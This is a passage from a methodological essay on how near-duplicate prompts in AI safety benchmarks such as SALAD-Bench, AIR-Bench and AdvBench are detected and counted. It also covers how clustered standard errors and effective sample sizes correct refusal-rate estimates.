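*Context Selection* used this procedure to set its threshold of 0.89, which had an F1 score of only 0.72. One pair with a similarity of 0.875 shared the phrase "covert influence" but stated different hypotheses. When true and false matches have similar scores, even the best threshold makes many errors.

Tacheny used human ratings to convert each model's cosine similarities to a common scale. The conversion is an increasing function, so it keeps the pairs in the same order, except that one version creates some ties. At a threshold of 0.8, precision across the six models ranged from 29.0% to 73.4% before conversion and from 78.9% to 85.9% after. The converted values no longer matched human ratings on two other datasets, where annotators had rated how related the sentences were. An evaluator looking for repeated harmful requests would therefore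 need human ratings of whether two prompts make the same request.

Using a comparison dataset to set the similarity threshold avoids most of the labelling. *CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark of copyright protections, takes 500 passages from its own corpus and 500 from a neutral one, and calculates the similarity of pairs across the two. The mean was about 0.33 and the standard deviation about 0.095. The threshold is the mean plus 3.09 standard deviations, or about 0.625. If the similarities follow a normal distribution, only 0.1% of unrelated pairs should exceed it. The actual rate of false matches on the calibration data was up to 0.4%.

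Wrongly linking even one in 1,000 pairs of prompts produces many false links in a large benchmark. An average SALAD-Bench leaf category has 323 prompts, which make about 52,000 pairs, so it would have about 52 false links. Comparing every pair in the whole benchmark would produce about 227,000.

An evaluator can compare two datasets at many thresholds instead of choosing one. *Intent Laundering* (2026) compares safety datasets with a baseline, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, at thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99. It uses a sample of GSM8K as large as each safety dataset, because a prompt in a larger dataset is more likely to have a near-duplicate. A higher rate of near-duplicates in the safety data suggests real repetition, but part of the gap could arise because one dataset covers a narrower range of topics.

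Kjorvezir and colleagues use a percentile threshold, which links a fixed share of pairs, such as the closest 10%. This works with any embedding model and suits their aim of choosing a smaller subset, but it can't measure repetition because it links the same share of pairs even if every prompt is distinct.

RedundantQA can help an evaluator choose an embedding model and a starting threshold, because it shows how many distractors are flagged with each additional paraphrase. But its quiz questions differ from harmful requests, so AIR-Bench and the MLCommons benchmark could provide more relevant tests. Prompts from the same family can serve as known near-duplicates. Prompts from different families in the same leaf can serve as distinct prompts, once somebody has checked that their base prompts don't overlap.

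### Prompts within one narrow leaf

Prompts in the same leaf share a subject, much of their vocabulary and often their form. Distinct requests therefore get high similarity scores, and a threshold based on unrelated texts will link many of them. RedundantQA shows a similar effect. MiniLM embeddings identified 62.5% of the paraphrases about popular culture and only 5.6% of the distractors. For economics, they identified 24.3% of the paraphrases and 51.4% of the distractors. One economics distractor replaces "aggregate demand" with "government debt" and leaves the rest of the question unchanged.

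Semantic caches, which store a chatbot's answers and reuse one when a new question is similar enough to an old one, have the same difficulty. A false match gives the user the wrong answer. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) reports that questions about code lie much closer together than everyday conversation because they draw on a limited vocabulary. At a similarity threshold of 0.80, 15% of the matches between code questions were false, compared with 3% at 0.90. For conversation, even 0.80 was strict enough to miss valid paraphrases.

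A higher threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026), a threshold of 0.80 gave an error rate of 34.3% on short search queries and 11.4% on chatbot prompts. Raising it to 0.97 reduced the error rate on search queries to 4.7%, but the share of queries with a match fell from 85.6% to 28.1%.

No similarity threshold works when a distinct prompt is at least as similar to the original as a true paraphrase is, because any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the distinct prompt. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes this point about caches, and it applies equally to benchmarks. The two spam-filter questions could easily be closer to each other than Maria's request is to its dialect version.

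The evaluator then has to use a low threshold to find candidates and have somebody read them. An average AIR-Bench leaf has 18 prompts and only 153 pairs, so a person can read them all. For larger leaves, a language model can do most of the reading. Spiesberger and colleagues found that even above a cosine similarity of 0.8, only 60 to 85% of their candidate pairs were true duplicates, so they had a language model judge the candidates. They checked the model against 190 items they labelled themselves. It recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the others. It was less reliable on partial matches. In one benchmark, it missed 30.4% of the pairs in which one task was only part of the other. A judge of safety prompts would need a clear rule for partial matches, because one harmful request often contains another.

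### From pairs to groups

After deciding which pairs are near-duplicates, the evaluator has to turn them into duplicate groups. Three invented prompts from a leaf on fake reviews show why the rule matters:

- A: "Write a five-star customer review of my café."
- B: "Write a five-star customer review of my café and a one-star review of the café next door."
- C: "Write a one-star customer review of the café next door."

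Suppose the similarity is 0.86 for prompts A and B, 0.84 for B and C, and 0.69 for A and C. At a threshold of 0.80, B is a near-duplicate of both A and C, but A and C are not near-duplicates of each other. Such cases are common because two prompts can each be similar to a third without being as similar to each other. Geometrically, the first two values imply only that the similarity of A and C is at least 0.45.

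One rule puts prompts in the same group if they are linked directly or through other prompts. It groups A, B and C together, although A praises one café and C attacks another. In a large benchmark, long chains of links can join prompts that have very little in common. The 227,000 false links calculated earlier for SALAD-Bench would give each prompt an average of 21. If they were spread at random, nearly the whole benchmark would become one group. A stricter rule requires every pair within a group to exceed the threshold, but then B could be grouped with either A or C, but not both.

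Greedy deletion takes the prompts in order and deletes each one that is too similar to a prompt it has already kept, without forming groups. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses this rule with a threshold of 0.90. The order can change the result. If B is too similar to both A and C, but A and C are not too similar to each other, the rule keeps A and C when it starts from A, but only B when it starts from B.

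The filter in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* looks similar but compares each item with every earlier one, including those it has deleted. By that formula, C goes because it resembles B, even though B is already gone. For the order A, B, C, the rules give:

| Rule | Prompts kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Link everything connected and keep one prompt per group | A | 67% |
| Delete a prompt if it resembles an earlier one that was kept | A and C | 33% |
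| Delete a prompt if it resembles any earlier one | A | 67% |

Another common figure is the share of prompts with a partner, meaning another prompt similar enough to meet the threshold. Here it is 100%, because A and C each have B as a partner. Afsar uses this measure and defines it explicitly, because a different definition would produce a different number.

If a benchmark has any near-duplicates, the share of prompts with a near-duplicate is higher than the share removed, because at least one prompt from each group stays. The size of the gap depends on how the prompts are grouped. Suppose 400 of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts have a near-duplicate. If they form 200 pairs, removing the copies deletes 200 prompts, or 20%. If they form four groups of 100, with every prompt in a group similar to all the others, it deletes 396, or nearly 40%.

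## How much duplication has been found in safety benchmarks

Researchers have published only a few measurements of repetition in safety benchmarks, and they don't all measure the same thing. In the most relevant one, which covers four benchmarks, a filter for near-duplicates removed 27% of the prompts in SALAD-Bench and 40% of those in AIR-Bench 2024. The results don't show whether the copies were in the same leaf category, a different leaf or another benchmark.

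### Four benchmarks before and after filtering

In August 2025, Zhu and colleagues compiled statistics on 152 safety benchmarks and filtered four of them for similar prompts. The four were SALAD-Bench, AIR-Bench, S-Eval (automatically generated tests) and SafetyBench (multiple-choice questions).

| Benchmark | Prompts before | Prompts after | Share kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 21,318 | 15,642 | 73.4% | 26.6% |
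| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 8,155 | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 3,391 | 59.6% | 40.4% |
| S-Eval | 20,000 | 8,740 | 43.7% | 56.3% |

Together the four benchmarks fell from 58,447 prompts to 35,928, a loss of 38.5%. The average SALAD-Bench leaf would shrink from 323 questions to 237, and the average AIR-Bench leaf from 18 prompts to about 11. Four benchmarks out of 152 are too few to tell how common such losses are.

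Zhu and colleagues write that more than 30% of the samples in each of the four benchmarks are redundant, but by their own counts SALAD-Bench lost 26.6% and SafetyBench lost 28.7%. The discrepancy is small, though it makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are. S-Eval lost more than twice as large a share of its prompts as SALAD-Bench.

The paper also introduces a competing benchmark, SafetyFlowBench, so its authors had an interest in finding redundancy in other benchmarks. They also checked each benchmark for prompts that resembled something in their pool of about two million harmful texts, counting two texts as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.75. SafetyFlowBench had a much lower rate than the four older benchmarks, but they had used the same threshold to remove similar prompts while building it, which gave it an advantage. This doesn't make the counts for the older benchmarks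 wrong, and anyone can repeat the filtering on the public prompts.

### Matches within and between benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues describe the filtering as deduplication between datasets and give few details about it. They built their own benchmark using a small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, with a threshold of 0.75, and probably used the same settings to get the counts. They don't estimate how many deletions were mistakes.

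How much duplication a study finds also depends on which prompts it compares. Suppose AIR-Bench has three versions of Maria's loan request and no other benchmark has anything like it. A filter that looks only for matches in other benchmarks keeps all three, while a filter that pools all the prompts and keeps one from each set of similar ones deletes two.

If SALAD-Bench also has a similar question, the first filter deletes it along with all three AIR-Bench prompts. The second filter keeps one of the four, and which one it keeps may depend only on the order in which the program reads the benchmarks. The 2,303 prompts removed from AIR-Bench could therefore be copies of each other, of prompts in other benchmarks, or a mixture of both.

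The later comparison with the pool of two million texts has the same ambiguity, because the pool contained SALAD-Bench, AIR-Bench and S-Eval. Zhu and colleagues excluded identical samples, so no prompt could match itself, but a reworded prompt could still match its own base prompt.

SALAD-Bench may overlap with other datasets, because Li and colleagues took 5,885 of its questions from public datasets that other designers also use. Zhu and colleagues mention that it includes questions from the older datasets Do-Not-Answer and ToxicChat. The filter removed 5,676 SALAD-Bench questions, few enough that all of them could have come from public datasets and none from the 15,433 written by the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. That is unlikely, because language models tend to repeat themselves. Li and colleagues had already filtered their questions for repeats before publishing them, which should have removed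 at least the most obvious copies.

The totals also don't show how the losses were distributed among the leaves. If SALAD-Bench lost questions evenly, each leaf would still have more than 200, which is plenty for a category score. But 20 average-sized leaves could have lost 284 of their 323 questions each while the other 46 lost none. The overall loss would be about the same, but the score for each of those 20 categories would be based on only 39 distinct questions.

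### How much of AIR-Bench's loss is deliberate

AIR-Bench deliberately includes two rewordings of each base prompt. If the earlier inference from its size is right, the benchmark has 1,898 base prompts and 3,796 rewordings. A filter that compared prompts within the benchmark could have produced the entire loss by deleting 61% of the rewordings, without finding any accidental copies.

The two types of rewording make this quite plausible. The authority versions probably have embeddings close to those of the base prompts, while the dialect versions may be further away. Deleting all 1,898 authority versions and about a fifth of the dialect versions (405) would give exactly the reported loss of 2,303.

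If the 3,391 remaining prompts came from only 1,898 families, at least 1,493 of them must be second or third versions of a request that the filter had already kept. The filter either missed at least 39% of the rewordings or never compared them with their base prompts. In both cases, the 59.6% of prompts that survived is far too high an estimate of AIR-Bench's share of distinct requests. That share can't exceed a third by design, and accidental overlap between base prompts would lower it further.

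If the filter looked only for matches in other benchmarks, it would tend to delete prompts in threes, because a base prompt that resembles a question in SALAD-Bench probably has rewordings that also resemble that question. The 2,303 deleted prompts could then come from as few as 768 base prompts, and the count would measure overlap between benchmarks.

The survey supports only the conclusion that AIR-Bench has many near-duplicates, which its designers intended. It provides no evidence for or against accidental ones.

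### Average similarity in AdvBench and HarmBench

Two studies from 2026 measured similarity in other safety benchmarks but did not count duplicates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots with the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Kaur used MiniLM embeddings and TF-IDF, an older method that represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight.

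| Method | Average similarity among benchmark prompts | Average similarity between benchmark prompts and user queries |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| MiniLM embeddings | 0.19 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to each other as they are to ordinary queries. This is expected, because requests for harmful help share a subject and much of their vocabulary, while ordinary queries cover a wide range of subjects.

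By a rough calculation, shared subject matter rather than near-duplicates must account for most of the gap. Suppose unrelated harmful requests were no more similar to each other than to everyday queries, averaging 0.055, and near-duplicates had a similarity of 0.9. About 16% of all pairs would then have to be near-duplicates to raise the overall average to 0.19. If the groups of near-duplicates were equal in size, the whole benchmark would consist of about six requests, each repeated dozens of times, which is far more repetition than either benchmark contains.

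A benchmark with low average similarity between prompts can still contain near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter found in *Intent Laundering* that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts have a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95. SALAD-Bench includes some AdvBench questions, so it may contain a few of these near-duplicates if Li and colleagues' filter missed them.

Kaur also measured distances between whole collections of prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as they were from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks cover a narrow and "partially redundant" range of harmful requests. The distances are weak support for redundancy, because benchmarks that largely repeated each other should be much closer to each other than to the user queries.

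The user queries are also a limited comparison, as Kaur acknowledges, because they represent ordinary use. Deliberate attempts to misuse a model might be much closer to the benchmark prompts. Testing this would need a large public collection of such attempts, which Kaur does not believe exists.

### Overlap between SORRY-Bench categories

The closest published evidence on near-duplicates across different leaf categories comes from Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, a content moderation benchmark. They argued that existing benchmarks draw sharp lines between harms that overlap in practice, using SORRY-Bench, which gives each prompt a single category, as their example.

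Each category's centroid is the average of the embeddings of all its prompts. The average cosine similarity across all pairs of centroids was 0.11. The highest was 0.289, between system intrusion and malware code generation, followed by 0.273 between political belief and extremist content, and 0.269 between sexual crimes and advice on adult content.

Dong and colleagues describe the closest categories as nearly indistinguishable in meaning. The mathematics doesn't support this. If every embedding has length 1, the average similarity between a prompt from category A and a prompt from category B is

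average similarity = |ā| |b̄| cos(ā, b̄)

where ā and b̄ are the two centroids. A centroid's length can't be more than 1, and it is shorter the more the prompts in its category differ. The average similarity between a system-intrusion prompt and a malware prompt is therefore at most 0.289. Suppose the average similarity within each category is 0.3, which makes each centroid about 0.55 long. The average across the two categories would then be only about 0.09.

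Most pairs of prompts from these two categories are therefore unlikely to be near-duplicates. A few could be, since a request to write a program that breaks into a network would fit either category, but an average over all the pairs would not show them. The centroids are mainly useful for identifying which categories are most likely to share near-duplicates.

Like Zhu and colleagues, Dong and colleagues compared an older benchmark with their own. In the part of GMP where each text has one label, the highest similarity between categories was only 0.168. But GMP's 12 categories form 66 pairs, while SORRY-Bench has more categories and therefore many more pairs that could have a high similarity. The average similarity between categories is close in the two benchmarks, at 0.093 for this part of GMP and 0.110 for SORRY-Bench. In GMP's multi-label set, where texts deliberately combine several harms,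 the average is 0.131.

### Counting duplicates in each leaf

No one appears to have published a count of near-duplicates for each leaf category of SALAD-Bench or AIR-Bench. Counting them would not be especially difficult, because the prompts and their categories are public.

AIR-Bench is the easier of the two to check. An evaluator would first match each base prompt with its rewordings and set them aside. With about six base prompts in each of its 314 leaf categories, the benchmark has roughly 5,000 pairs of base prompts that share a category. At ten seconds per pair, one person could judge in about 14 hours which pairs make essentially the same request. This would count the accidental duplicates without an embedding model or threshold, and show how many distinct requests each category score depends on.

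SALAD-Bench is too large for this. Its questions form at least 3.4 million pairs within leaves, so an evaluator would have to narrow them down with embeddings before anyone read them. The results would be most informative if they kept several types of match apart:

- Matches between two model-written questions in the same leaf would show how much the generation method repeated itself.
- Matches that involve a question from a public dataset would show how much repetition SALAD-Bench inherited.
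- Matches between sibling leaves would reveal sentences that recur with one word changed.

For each leaf, the evaluator could report the share of questions that have a near-duplicate and the share that a filter would remove. The theft category, with 964 questions, would be a good place to start because larger leaves probably have more repetition.

The stereotype leaves need an extra step. A sentence about older workers and the same sentence about a religious group may have quite different embeddings, because the group is the most distinctive part of each. Replacing every group's name with the same neutral word before comparing the sentences would make such copies easy to find. The evaluator should report them separately from other matches.

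Much of the data needed to study duplication further already exists. Shaik and colleagues collected replies from 26 small models to every prompt in both benchmarks, with a score for each reply. They also calculated embeddings for the prompts and replies to check whether the replies were on topic. Comparing the prompt embeddings would give a first list of candidate duplicates for every leaf. The scores would then show how often a model that replies safely to one prompt also replies safely to its near-duplicate, which determines how much information the second prompt adds.

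## How repetition reduces the effective sample size

Survey researchers often interview several people in the same village, and some information is lost to repetition because neighbors tend to give similar answers. Statisticians worked out long ago how to measure this loss, and the same formulas apply to prompt families.

### The variance of an average

Suppose a category has *n* prompts, and each one scores 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. Let σ² be the variance of a single score. For a refusal rate *p* it equals *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at a rate of 50%. The variance of the average score is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *n*²:

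Var(s̄) = (1/n²) [Σᵢ Var(sᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ)]

If the prompts are independent, every covariance is zero and the variance is σ²/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured average.

Now suppose the prompts come in groups of *m*. Any two scores in the same group have correlation ρ, and scores from different groups are independent. Each prompt has *m* − 1 partners, so the second sum has *n*(*m* − 1) terms that aren't zero, and each equals ρσ². The variance becomes

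Var(s̄) = (σ²/n) [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which shows how much the grouping multiplies the variance. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups rather than within them. If a model refuses half of a category's prompts overall and refuses one prompt in a group, the probability that it refuses another prompt in that group is 50% when ρ is 0, 75% when ρ is 0.5, and 95% when ρ is 0.9.

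Even a weak correlation within groups can substantially reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. Kaur applies the formula to safety prompts from templates and paraphrase families. With a ρ of 0.1, groups of 10 have a design effect of 1.9, and groups of 25 have one of 3.4.

The MLCommons benchmark has far larger groups. About 26,250 of its hate prompts come from 50 activity fragments, or 525 prompts per fragment. If ρ were 0.1, those prompts would be equivalent to about 490 independent ones. Doubling the number of prompts per fragment would raise the effective sample size by only about four, because it cannot exceed the number of groups divided by ρ, which is 500 here. The estimate of 490 may be too high, because the formula treats prompts from different fragments as independent, but they can share a template or a protected group.

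### Groups of different sizes

When group sizes differ, a group of size *m* contributes *m*(*m* − 1) covariances. Adding these up over all groups gives a more general design effect:

1 + (Σm²/n − 1)ρ

The term Σm²/n is the average size of the group that a randomly chosen prompt belongs to. Suppose ten prompts form one group of nine and one group of one. The average group has five prompts, but Σm²/n is 8.2 because nine of the ten prompts are in the large group. If ρ is 1, the effective sample size is only about 1.2. With two groups of five, it would be 2.

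The size of the largest groups therefore matters a great deal, and a count of groups doesn't show it.

### One AIR-Bench leaf

If the earlier inference about AIR-Bench's structure is right, the 18 prompts in an average leaf category form six families of three. The design effect is then 1 + 2ρ. For a model that refuses half the prompts, the results are:

| ρ (assumed) | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% half-width |
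|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 18 | 23 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 9 | 33 points |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 39 points |

The values of ρ are assumptions, and a real model's ρ could fall anywhere in this range or outside it. If the 18 prompts are independent, a measured refusal rate of 50% is compatible with true rates from 27% to 73%. At a ρ of 0.9, that interval widens to 11% to 89%, which hardly narrows down how the model handles the category.

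### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator who has the score for every prompt doesn't need to assume a value for ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended a method from the social sciences that takes the correlation directly from the results. It adds a correction to the ordinary squared standard error:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ,c − s̄)(sⱼ,c − s̄)

Here *c* runs over the groups, which statisticians call clusters, and *i* and *j* run over the prompts within each group. A pair of prompts adds to the error if both scores are on the same side of the overall average and reduces it if they are on opposite sides.

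Suppose a model refuses all three prompts in two of the leaf's families, none in two others, two in the fifth family and one in the sixth, for nine refusals out of 18. Every score is 0.5 above or below the average, so each pair within a family contributes 0.25 if its scores match and −0.25 if they differ. The formula counts each pair twice, once in each order, so the four uniform families contribute 1.5 each and the two mixed ones −0.5 each, for a total of 5. The ordinary standard error is 12.1 percentage points and the clustered one is 17.4, close to the value expected from the design effect for a ρ of 0.5.

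Miller describes the formula as a "sliding scale". The correction is about zero if scores within a group are uncorrelated. If the scores within each group always agree and the groups are the same size, each group counts as a single observation.

The correction can be large. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H and 3.05 times on DROP, both of which ask several questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. These translations resemble AIR-Bench's rewordings because the wording changes but the task doesn't. A ratio of 1.88 means that MGSM's 2,500 items give the same precision as about 700 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.28.

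### Why these intervals are unreliable for one leaf

The 1.96 rule assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this assumption, but the approximation is good only for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the rule on simulated results with 3 to 100 questions. With 100 independent questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often.

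For independent prompts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and stays between 0% and 100%. For nine refusals out of 18, it runs from about 29% to 71%.

Miller's correction doesn't solve the problem for small groups of related prompts. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval contained the true value often enough when there were few questions. With six families, the clustered standard error is a very rough estimate. If every family in the leaf had split two to one, with nine refusals in total as before, the clustered standard error would have been 7.4 points, well below the ordinary 12.1. An evaluator could easily mistake this smaller error for high precision, when it may be due to chance.

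In this test, only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate worked at all the sample sizes. The group rates vary around an overall rate, and the model estimates the overall rate and the amount of variation together. It needs a starting assumption about how much the groups vary, and with so few groups that assumption can affect the result.

### When a model refuses everything

The normal interval fails if a model refuses all 18 prompts. The scores don't vary, so both standard errors are zero and the interval contains only 100%.

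A better approach is to calculate how high the true failure rate could be before a result with no failures became unlikely. If the prompts are independent and the model fails on a share *p* of such requests, the chance of no failures in 18 prompts is (1 − *p*)¹⁸. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 15%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the model always treats the three versions of a request alike, there are only six independent results. The chance of no failures is then (1 − *p*)⁶, and the upper bound rises to about 39%.

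For the cases in between, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate, much like the Bayesian model above. Kaur warns against using effective sample sizes in exact calculations like the previous formula, which need a whole number of independent trials.

For a family of three with a ρ of 0.5, the model's chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)(1 − *p*/2)(1 − *p*/3). The chance of no failures across six families is then 5% when *p* is about 25%, while the shortcut with nine independent prompts gives a *p* of 28%. At a ρ of 0.9, the corresponding values are 36% and 37%. The shortcut is slightly too cautious in both cases, but the error is small compared with the difference between 15% and 39%.

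A clean result also can't be used to estimate ρ, because outcomes don't vary between or within families. An evaluator would have to take ρ from other leaves or assume the worst case. This will happen often with models that have strong safety training, since they produce many clean leaves.

### A duplicate check in FUSE

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 200 queries to test 12 commercial models for dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology. They measured how often the models complied and how useful the answers would be to somebody planning harm. Unusually for this field, they also checked the queries for near-duplicates and estimated their effect on precision.

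Jin and colleagues compared the 200 queries by Jaccard similarity, using sequences of eight characters. No two were identical, but at a threshold of 0.80 they formed 162 groups. All the near-duplicates came from ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, whose 66 queries formed 28 groups. Jin and colleagues concluded that the 200 queries have an effective sample size of 162, and that an interval calculated as if all 200 were independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

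This factor is right only if each group counts once. The group sizes that Jin and colleagues list make it possible to calculate the effect on a plain average over all 200 queries, which their paper doesn't do:

| Group size | Groups | Queries | Sum of squared sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 144 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 49 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
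| 1 | 152 | 152 | 152 |
| Total | 162 | 200 | 486 |

Dividing 486 by 200 gives 2.43, so the design effect is 1 + 1.43ρ. With perfect correlation (ρ = 1), the 200 queries are equivalent to about 82 independent ones, and the interval should be 1.56 times as wide as the ordinary interval. With a ρ of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 117, and the factor is 1.31. The published factor of 1.11 would be correct for the plain average if ρ were about 0.16.

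The two answers differ because a plain average gives the group of 12 queries twelve times the weight of a single query. If a model responds to all 12 in the same way, that one response makes up 6% of the score. The three largest groups contain 14% of the queries but cause 86% of the increase in variance. Averaging within each group first, and then averaging the 162 results, removes this extra weight. The effective sample size is then 162 even with perfect correlation.

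The same mistake is easy to make with the formula for equal groups. Setting *m* to the average group size of 1.23 queries and ρ to 1 gives exactly the published factor.

Jin and colleagues recalculated their results without the duplicates and found that the ranking of the 12 models hardly changed. They also report intervals for the severity of harmful answers, computed with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. Those intervals may already account for some of the repetition, so the factors above apply only to intervals that treat all 200 queries as independent.

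### Similar text and correlated responses

Jin and colleagues grouped queries by wording alone, so a ρ of 1 is a worst case rather than an estimate. Several of the ProtocolQA queries probably quote the same protocol but ask about different steps. Such queries could be more than 80% similar in wording, and a model might still refuse one and answer another.

It is also unclear how much AIR-Bench's rewordings reduce the effective sample size. If an appeal to authority often changes a model's answer, the model's answers to the base prompt and the authority version will be weakly correlated, even though the two texts are almost the same.

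Even identical prompts don't always have a ρ of 1, because a model may refuse a request on one occasion and answer it on the next. Let *x* be the probability that a model refuses a given prompt. The variance of the scores has two parts, and Miller's paper gives the formula for splitting them:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]

The first part comes from differences between prompts, and the second from the model's randomness on each prompt. Two replies to the same prompt share only the first part, so the correlation between them is Var(*x*) divided by the total variance.

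In one of Miller's examples, *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two parts are then 1/12 and 1/6, so ρ is one third. If an evaluator sent six prompts to this model three times each, the 18 replies would be equivalent to about 11 independent ones. A second model might also refuse half of all requests on average, but do so by always refusing half of the prompts and always answering the rest. Its ρ would be 1, and its 18 replies on the same test would be equivalent to only six independent ones.

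The effective sample size therefore depends on both the benchmark and the model. In an extreme case from FUSE's refusal results, GPT-3.5-Turbo complied with all 200 queries, so its refusal scores don't vary and ρ is undefined. Claude Opus 4.5 gave no usable answer to 23% of the queries, so its ρ could be estimated. The severity scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers do vary and have a separate ρ.

Kaur cites a published example in which repeated replies make a result hard to interpret. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 describes a test with 328 prompts and five replies to each, in which four prompts drew a harmful response. The failure rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But a user receives a single reply, and the 1,640 replies were not independent. For one of the four prompts, about half the replies were harmful. The report doesn't give the total number of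 harmful replies, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per reply.

An evaluator can estimate ρ by multiplying the two scores' deviations from the average for every pair of prompts in the same family, averaging these products, and dividing by the variance of the scores. For the invented leaf with nine refusals, this gives 0.56. Six families are far too few for a reliable estimate, so it makes sense to pool many leaves.

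The deviations should then be measured from each leaf's own average. Otherwise, if a model refuses every prompt in one leaf and none in another, its responses within each family would appear perfectly correlated, even though all the variation is between the leaves.

This correlation also differs from Wang and colleagues' ranking redundancy. If every model refuses all versions of one request and answers all versions of another, ranking redundancy is undefined, but each model's replies are perfectly correlated within each family of versions.

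### Is a benchmark a sample at all?

All these calculations treat the prompts as a sample from a larger set of possible requests. One could object that AIR-Bench is a fixed list of 5,694 prompts, and that anyone who repeats the test will use the same list, so the choice of prompts adds no sampling error to adjust for.

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) makes a version of this argument about language models that screen research papers for literature reviews. If an evaluator has the model's decision on every abstract in a review, the data are "the complete population not a sample", and confidence intervals are optional for a single dataset with fully reported results.

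Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, works out the mathematics of treating a benchmark as a fixed set of problems. When measuring a model's performance on that particular set, the only noise comes from the model's random variation across repeated attempts at the same problem, not from differences between problems. Suppose a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Every run gives exactly 50%, so the uncertainty is zero, but the ordinary formula still gives a confidence interval several percentage points wide.

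If a benchmark is treated as a finite population, duplicates do not reduce precision. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) takes this approach, estimating a model's score on the whole list of questions from a subset of them. The method can match the precision of random selection with up to five times fewer queries. However, it estimates the average over the list, so a request that appears 12 times is counted 12 times.

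The objection is correct for some purposes. If a company wants to know whether a new version of its model does better than the old one on AIR-Bench itself, only the fixed list of questions matters. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the listed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider intervals because they have to allow for which questions the designers happened to choose. NIST tested 22 models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

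Safety scores are usually meant to generalize. An evaluator includes the request about Maria to learn how a bank's chatbot handles loan decisions in general, not because a customer will send that exact text. The prompts are therefore a sample, even if nobody drew them at random.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that correlation within groups is not a sufficient reason to cluster standard errors. Their paper is about economic data, where the groups are often regions. If researchers pick people at random from a whole country, they don't need to cluster by region, even if people in the same region have similar incomes. They do need to cluster if they first pick a few regions and then interview people only there, because the sample misses the other regions.

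Each of AIR-Bench's finest risk categories covers many requests besides the few base prompts its designers chose, and rewording those prompts doesn't cover the other requests. Clustering by prompt family is therefore appropriate for claims about a whole category.

Accidental copies are harder to classify. Suppose an evaluator draws 18 messages at random from a bank's chat logs, and two are nearly identical. Because the evaluator drew each message separately and the repeat reflects how often customers ask that question, the ordinary standard error is correct for the average over customers' messages.

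Most of SALAD-Bench's questions come from repeatedly prompting one language model, which is more like sampling from chat logs than rewording base prompts. The ordinary standard error would be roughly right for the average over the questions that model tends to write, but few people would want to know that average. An evaluator who wants every distinct request to count equally has to average within each duplicate group first. The number of groups then limits the precision, and requests that the model rarely writes may still be missing.

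An evaluator can't tell from the scores which case applies. Abadie and colleagues point out that a sample contains no information about whether there are groups outside it, so the evaluator has to know how the designers produced the prompts.

Clustering standard errors when it isn't needed can make them too large. In a 2017 version of the same paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues simulated a population of 10 million people in 100 groups and drew 1% of them at random, so that every group was in the sample. Clustered standard errors were about seven times too large, and intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time always contained it.

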